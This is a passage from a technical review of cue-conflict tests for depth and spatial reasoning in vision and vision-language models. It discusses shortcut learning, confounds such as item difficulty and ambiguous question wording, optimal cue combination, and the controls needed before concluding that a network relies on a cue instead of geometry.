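The final version gives nearly the same distances at every zoom on the kinds of scenes it learned from, but its accuracy on ordinary KITTI and DIODE photographs is lower. Weighting the second term three times as heavily barely reduced the KITTI error. The estimates can also agree across zoom levels and still be wrong. In the KITTI street scene where the laser measured 21.3 metres, the retrained network estimated 34.7, 35.5 and 34.8 metres at the three zoom levels.

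The correction was only partial outside the training collections. On DIODE, α fell to about 0.4 both indoors and outdoors, and with the real zoom lens it fell from 0.74 to 0.59. The network also still responded strongly to apparent size. When Noor and Arifin shrank a whole picture to half size on a plain background, the network's distance estimates should have stayed the same, but they grew by 52 percent, compared with 79 percent before training. The network has thus learned to compensate for many enlarged pictures without learning a general rule for combining size with focal length.

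The effect of training only the part of Depth Pro that estimates focal length also depended on the training scenes. This training reduced α from 0.46 to 0.09 on NYUv2 but raised it from −0.01 to 0.44 on outdoor DIODE photographs, where Depth Pro had passed the test before this training.

The blur shortcut seems to come mainly from the training task. Noor and Arifin also froze all of Depth Anything V2 and trained a small add-on that multiplies each depth map by one number. Without the blur term, the add-on learned the same shortcut, and blur alone changed its KITTI depths by 23.6 percent. The add-on and the fully trained network use the same transformer, so this result doesn't show that every architecture would learn the shortcut.

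### Teaching a model to use a supplied scale

The clearest evidence that training can create a shortcut comes from a task in which the model receives the scale in words. Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given*, asked for speeds, sizes and other quantities in videos after supplying a known length, speed or acceleration. If the prompt makes every such quantity k times as large, the same video still fits the description and the correct answer also becomes k times as large. They measured a response slope s such that

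answer after rescaling / answer before rescaling ≈ k^s

A model that uses the reference correctly has a slope of 1, and one that always gives the usual size or speed of the object has a slope of 0. Eight current models had median slopes of 0.69 to 0.94. At 0.7, a tenfold increase in the reference increases the answer only fivefold. Slopes were lowest on internet footage, with a median of 0.42 across the models, compared with 0.93 on clips without a background. The models may therefore rely partly on the usual size of familiar things instead of the reference in the prompt.

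Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on simulated videos, using either its own answers or the exact ones as targets. They either kept the targets at the true scale or rescaled the reference and the target together. They tested the model on videos of a sliding block, a kind of motion absent from training. The score is the percentage of ten error limits that the answers meet, averaged over five scales.

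| Training target | Scales used in training | Response slope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.66 | 20.8 |
| Model's own answer | True scale only | 0.71 | 25.9 |
| Model's own answer | Reference rescaled, answer unchanged | 0.06 | 17.0 |
| Model's own answer | Reference and answer rescaled | 0.94 | 30.0 |
| Exact answer | True scale only | 0.18 | 18.8 |
| Exact answer | Reference and answer rescaled | 0.92 | 34.8 |

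The two rows with exact answers use the same network, questions and number of training steps. Training only on correct answers at the true scale made the model largely ignore the reference, presumably because it could learn the typical magnitudes in the videos instead. Its score at the true scale still rose by 9.4 points, so it would have appeared to improve on an ordinary benchmark. Rescaling the reference and the answer together made the typical magnitudes unreliable, and the model learned to follow the reference.

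This supports the idea that driving networks could learn a fixed camera position from accurate but unvaried training data. It is only an analogy, because Tan and colleagues state the scale in the prompt, while a depth network has to find evidence of the camera in the picture. A model with a slope of 1 can also be wrong by the same factor at every scale.

The model trained on its own rescaled answers had a slope of 0.96 at six scales it had not been trained on, including two outside the training range, so it had not just memorised the five training scales. On QuantiPhy, a benchmark of real and rendered videos with more varied objects, its slope rose only from 0.33 to 0.57. Its average score there rose from 17.1 to 23.4, but at half the true scale it was 5.3 points less accurate than before training.

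## What can these tests not show?

A cue-conflict test directly shows only that a network makes more errors on one group of pictures than on another. To conclude that the network uses the cue instead of geometry, one needs several further premises:

- The pictures on which the cue misleads are no harder in any other way.
- A network that recovered the geometry would not follow the cue as well.
- The altered pictures still contain the normal evidence of depth, and the network can handle their style.
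- The network follows the cue that the tester named, and not a related one.
- The network takes the question in the sense that the tester intended.

Each premise can fail, and how much that matters varies from test to test.

### Harder pictures

Suppose an observer ignores the cue and recovers the layout with some random error, getting 95 percent of easy items right and 70 percent of hard ones. If a fifth of the items are hard when the cue is right and four fifths are hard when it is wrong, the observer scores 90 percent when the cue is right and 75 percent when it is wrong. The 15-point shortcut gap comes entirely from the difference in difficulty.

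The remedy is to compare items of equal difficulty. Dan fits a logistic regression to predict the chance of a correct answer from an item's measured difficulty and whether its cue is right. He then uses the regression to predict accuracy on each item twice, once with a right cue and once with a wrong one, keeping the difficulty the same. The average difference between the two predictions is the adjusted gap, which would be zero for the observer above.

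This works only if the items where the cue gives the right answer overlap in difficulty with those where it gives the wrong one, as the "fits" statements do. Among "fits" statements with difficulty values found in both groups, the commercial models had gaps of 38 to 66 points. The gaps were still 26 to 59 points after Dan weighted the groups to match in difficulty.

The "between" statements on which the cue is right overlap too little with those on which it is wrong. Object C counts as between A and B if it lies within 10 degrees of the line joining them, as seen from either end, and as not between if it is at least 30 degrees off. An object far off the line on the ground usually looks far off it in the picture too, so among false statements the cue is wrong mainly when C is closer to the line. C is 30 to 60 degrees off the line in all 30 of the false statements on which the cue is wrong,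 but in only 4 of the 30 on which it is right. With so few comparable statements, the adjusted gap depends on the statistical method. For GPT-5.5, three methods give gaps of 29, 31 and 8 points.

"Touching" has a similar problem. Whenever two objects touch and the cue is wrong, a third object hides the point of contact. Opus 5.5 got only 10 percent of these hidden contacts right, but it was always right about objects that were apart. A careful observer might also answer "not touching" when no contact is visible. Leaving out "between" and "touching" reduces the average gap on the medium set from 21 to 12 points for Opus 5.5, from 35 to 27 for GPT-5.5 and from 25 to 21 for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

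Adjustment also corrects only for the kinds of difficulty that someone has measured. Dan's list doesn't include the slant of the gap. In the scene with the yellow ball, the gap is 2.10 units wide but spans only 16 pixels. Underestimating that span by 3 pixels would give a width of about 1.7 units, barely more than the ball's 1.67. An observer with sound geometry could therefore make more errors on slanted gaps.

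But random error alone cannot explain why GPT-5.5 scored only 33 percent on the misleading "fits" statements at low reasoning effort. An observer whose errors fall equally often on either side of the truth is right at least half the time on any two-choice question, however large the errors are. GPT-5.5 must therefore have erred systematically towards how large things appear in the picture. It could have done so by comparing pixels directly or by estimating a three-dimensional layout with too little depth. This argument does not apply at high reasoning effort, where GPT-5.5 scored 57 percent.

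### When following a cue is sensible

Even an observer with sound geometry should give some weight to a reliable cue, because its own measurements contain errors. The usual model in research on human vision, for which Dan cites Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995), weights each estimate by its reliability. If G is the estimate from geometry, C is the estimate from the cue, and σ_G and σ_C are the standard deviations of their errors, the best combination of two independent estimates is

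(G/σ_G² + C/σ_C²) / (1/σ_G² + 1/σ_C²)

The car we shrank to half its size is 19.8 metres away judging by its position on the road, and 39.6 metres away judging by its size. If the typical errors are 4 metres for position and 8 metres for size, the best estimate gives position four times the weight and comes to 23.8 metres. Size has shifted the estimate by 4 metres, even though the observer relies mainly on position.

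The same policy can produce a large shortcut gap. Suppose that geometry alone identifies the closer of two objects 84 percent of the time, with normally distributed errors, and that the lower object is closer in 85.3 percent of photographs, as in CV-Bench. An observer that combines geometry and the height cue optimally gets 91 percent of such photographs right. Its accuracy is 97 percent where the cue is right and 55 percent where the cue is wrong, a gap of 42 points. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of photograph, its accuracy would fall to 76 percent, below the 84 percent it would get from geometry alone.

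Dan's comparison of correlations doesn't fully solve this problem. This optimal observer's answers would correlate with height in the image at 0.79, although the true values correlate with it at only 0.71. The commercial models' correlations of 0.73 to 0.75 on the same photographs therefore don't prove that the models overuse this cue.

A result would still count against geometry if the estimate never changed when the true layout changed and the cue stayed the same. If geometry had any weight in the combination, the estimate would have to change. The claim that a network uses a cue "instead of geometry" requires that geometry have no weight. By the same logic, apparent size had no detectable weight in van Dijk and de Croon's four driving networks.

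An observer that weights cue and geometry sensibly should also rely less on the cue when the geometric evidence is clearer. Dan divided the statements into thirds by their distance from the decision threshold. The gaps over all relations were 18 to 42 points in the closest third and −4 to 22 points in the farthest third. This decline fits the prediction, whereas an equally large gap in the clearest cases would be much harder to reconcile with sound geometry.

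### Pictures that break something else

Changing one cue usually disturbs others. Zou and Marttinen choose each rendered object's distance, apparent size and image position independently, then calculate the real size and place in the room that produce them. With their settings, real sizes can differ almost sixfold, and objects can hang in mid-air. Pasting objects into images can also cause problems. MonoDepth missed a pasted fridge until van Dijk and de Croon added a shadow. When such pictures provide poor evidence, a network might rely on a cue that normally has little effect on its estimates.

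The rendered style alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, because Qwen3-VL-8B scores 94.4 percent in Zou and Marttinen's consistent condition, which uses the same rooms and shapes. The plain grey ground in CueClash might have given the models too little evidence of distance, so Dan replaced it with a checkerboard, whose squares look smaller as they recede. The gap stayed the same within the margin of error.

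Photographs avoid impossible combinations of cues, but they don't isolate the cause of an error. In 64 of the 88 CV-Bench photographs where the farther object has the lower box, that object also has the larger box, so height and size both mislead. In the other 24, only height misleads. The commercial models do better on the 64 than on the 24, whereas a model that added up the two cues would do worse.

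| Model | Only height misleads (24 photographs) | Height and size mislead (64 photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.5% | 85.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.5% | 82.8% |

Dan takes this as a sign that the type of photograph affects the results. The gap also varies with the source of the pictures. For GPT-5.5, the gap for the lower box is 33 points on photographs from SUN RGB-D and 3 points on computer-generated interiors from Hypersim. Each figure is rough because it rests on about 40 misleading pictures, but a 30-point difference is hard to attribute to one fixed bias in the model.

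### Cues that still give the right answer

A conflict test can't show whether a network relies on a cue that the tester left intact. For example, the commercial models' gaps of about zero on Dan's "closer" statements show only that the models don't rely on pixel area. The lower object is always the closer one in those statements, so the models could still be relying on vertical position.

The test for "between" leaves a less obvious cue intact. A straight line on the ground stays straight in a photograph, so one can check whether three objects are in line by comparing the points where they meet the ground, without estimating depth. Dan's cue instead uses the centres of the objects' visible regions, which shift with the objects' heights. A program that uses only the lowest visible point of each object is right on 98 percent of the statements for which Dan's cue gives the wrong answer in the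 easy set, 80 percent in the medium set and 58 percent in the hard set.

A model that used this rule would have passed the easy set with almost no gap. The commercial models had gaps of 42 to 47 points there, so they evidently don't use it. Their errors may come from comparing the wrong part of each object. Even a model that can reconstruct the ground could misread the picture in this way.

The alternative for "taller" is to measure each object against the horizon, using Hoiem and colleagues' relation. A program that does this gets 23, 42 and 88 percent of the cue-wrong statements right in the easy, medium and hard sets. It does worse in the easy and medium sets partly because the cameras there look down more steeply. This relation is part of the geometry, unlike the lowest-point rule, so a model that relied on it would not simply be taking a shortcut.

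The same problem affects the evidence on apparent size. In Zou and Marttinen's size conflicts, the two objects' centres are level in the picture and the farther object is larger. If the objects are balls 60 and 40 pixels across, the larger ball's lower edge is 10 pixels lower. A model that picked the object with the lower edge would choose the larger, farther ball and appear to follow size. Qwen3-VL-32B's 34.6 percent in this condition may therefore reflect height in the image. Adding scenes with the lower edges level, instead of the centres, would help separate the two explanations.

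Dan recommends balancing the cue a competent observer of pictures would use, such as where an object touches the ground or how far it is below the horizon. Otherwise a network can score well on a benchmark by reading pictures skilfully, without three-dimensional understanding.

### Different readings of the question

Suppose two posts stand 4 metres apart and a ball lies midway between them but 1.15 metres to one side. The ball is 30 degrees off the line between the posts when seen from either one, so it is not between them by Dan's rule, though many people would say that it is. The table gives the gap in points for "between" on the medium set, with and without an exact definition in the prompt.

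| Input | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 45 | 43 | 43 |
| Picture and definition | 18 | 37 | 28 |
| Ground coordinates, no picture | 28 | 23 | 10 |
| Ground coordinates and definition, no picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gaps of 10 to 28 points in the third row must come from how the models interpret the word, because those prompts contain only coordinates and no picture to misjudge. Adding the definition removes the gaps. When the prompt includes the picture, the definition helps Opus 5.5 most and makes little difference to GPT-5.5.

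A fuller explanation can also reveal how the test was made. In another version of the prompt, Dan told the models only which near misses the benchmark leaves out, for example by saying that objects that don't touch are always well apart. Opus 5.5's accuracy on hidden contacts rose from 10 to 83 percent. The prompt added no evidence about the scene, but it let the model infer that objects that looked close together must be touching.

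"Closer" is ambiguous too, because it can refer to straight-line distance or to depth along the camera's viewing direction. An object 30 degrees to one side at a depth of 4.8 metres is 5.5 metres from the camera, so it is closer than an object 5 metres straight ahead by depth but farther by straight-line distance. Dan uses only pairs whose depths differ by at least 15 percent, so the two readings can conflict only when the object with less depth is about 30 degrees or more off centre, near the edge of the picture. This ambiguity can therefore explain few of the errors on "closer".

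### What carries over from texture and shape

Similar problems affect the older conflict test for image classifiers, which uses style transfer to give the shape of one category the texture of another. Kim and colleagues asked people to name both categories in such images. Participants got the shape right 78 percent of the time but the texture only 42 percent. When people often can't recognise one of the cues, a network's preference for the other is hard to interpret.

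Style transfer doesn't fully separate shape from texture either. Kim and colleagues compared many networks' accuracy on the shapes in stylised images with their accuracy on plain outlines and silhouettes. The "shape" in the stylised images behaved like an object's edges but not like its overall form, and the "texture" still contained some shape.

The scoring also distorts the results because it considers only 16 broad categories. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, and "rabbit" is not one of the 16, the benchmark records "cat". For a group of convolutional networks, the first choice among all categories matched the shape in 4 percent of images and the texture in 21 percent. Restricting the categories raised these figures to 20 and 30 percent. The scoring alone therefore raised the share of matching answers that followed shape from 16 to 40 percent.

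These weaknesses help explain why studies of texture and shape reached opposite conclusions. Kim and colleagues found that, among networks with the same architecture but different training, those that preferred texture were more accurate on ordinary images. Networks that preferred shape were more accurate when the training was the same and the architectures differed. Reducing the networks' numerical precision lowered their accuracy but raised their measured preference for shape.

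As a replacement, they propose REFINED-BIAS, which shows each cue in a separate image. Its 6,000 source images cover ten categories that are recognisable mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that are recognisable mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The shape images contain white outlines on black, and the texture images contain rearranged patches from inside the object. For each cue, the score is

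sensitivity = average of 1/r

where r is the rank of the correct category among all the categories the network knows. A correct first choice counts as 1, a correct second choice as 0.5 and a correct hundredth choice as 0.01. Reporting both sensitivities shows when a preference changes only because the network has become worse at using one cue. With reduced precision, both fell.

People recognised 99 percent of the shapes and 87 percent of the textures, so the new images are much clearer. But the cues are now in separate images, so they no longer conflict. The test measures how well a network can use each cue alone, and a network that does better with one cue may still follow the other when both are present. Kim and colleagues also judge their benchmark partly by whether training methods have the effects they expect, so it is weaker evidence against those expectations.

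The problem of unequal and mixed cues applies fully to depth tests too. The strengths of size and height in the image can't be measured in a common unit, and enlarging an object also moves its lower edge, which changes the height cue. Poor recognisability is another shared problem, as the missed fridge and the hidden contacts show.

The scoring problems matter less because a two-choice depth question offers every possible answer. A forced choice can still hide a model's uncertainty. Zou and Marttinen, for example, compare only the scores a model gives to the letters A and B. A shortcut gap can also shrink because a model gets worse at the easy items, as Qwen2.5-VL-3B did on CV-Bench after further training.

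### What a pass proves

A small gap with high accuracy shows that a model does not depend on the named cue in the pictures tested. The model may still follow another cue, like the program that judges "between" from the lowest visible points. It may also have learned exceptions to the named cue from similar pictures, which would not help it in other scenes. Dan therefore treats a small gap on CueClash as evidence of only one part of three-dimensional understanding.

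The number of test items also limits the conclusion. If a model is right on 90 percent of both groups and each group has 60 items, the accuracy gap between the groups is uncertain by about 11 points either way. Reducing that uncertainty to 5 points requires about 280 items in each group.

Adding more pictures to a test doesn't help if they all show the same flat floor from the same kind of camera, because a network can then do as well with fixed values for the camera height and focal length as with measured ones.

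### Controls for a strong claim

To show that a network follows a cue instead of geometry, an experimenter would need to combine several controls:

1. Write a simple program for each plausible cue, including the ground contact point, and choose pictures on which the programs disagree.
2. Match cue-right and cue-wrong pictures for the size of the true difference, the slant and the amount hidden, so that the result doesn't depend on a later adjustment.
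3. Check that people can answer the questions from the pictures, and that the model can answer them from exact coordinates.
4. Change the cue while the layout stays the same, then change the layout while the cue stays the same, and measure both responses.
5. Repeat the test on photographs from several sources, and report accuracy for each group beside the gap.

A second camera view of the same scene is a useful check because the cue can change while the truth stays the same. Dan tested 465 statements this way and scored each answer against the cue in the new view. GPT-5.5 still had a gap of 30 points (interval 19 to 42), so its errors changed with the cue. The gaps of 3 points for Opus 5.5 and 9 for Gemini 3.6 Flash could be due to chance, because only 68 statements had a misleading cue in the second view.

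An experimenter with access to the network's internal states could change its signal for distance and its signal for height in the image separately, to test which of them affects the answer. This requires scenes in which distance and height in the image vary independently, but in CueClash their correlation is −0.94.

The opposite claim, that a network uses geometry, requires a stricter form of the fourth control. The network's estimates must stay correct, even for unfamiliar objects, when focal length, camera height, pitch and ground slope change one at a time. The test must also give the network enough evidence of each change.
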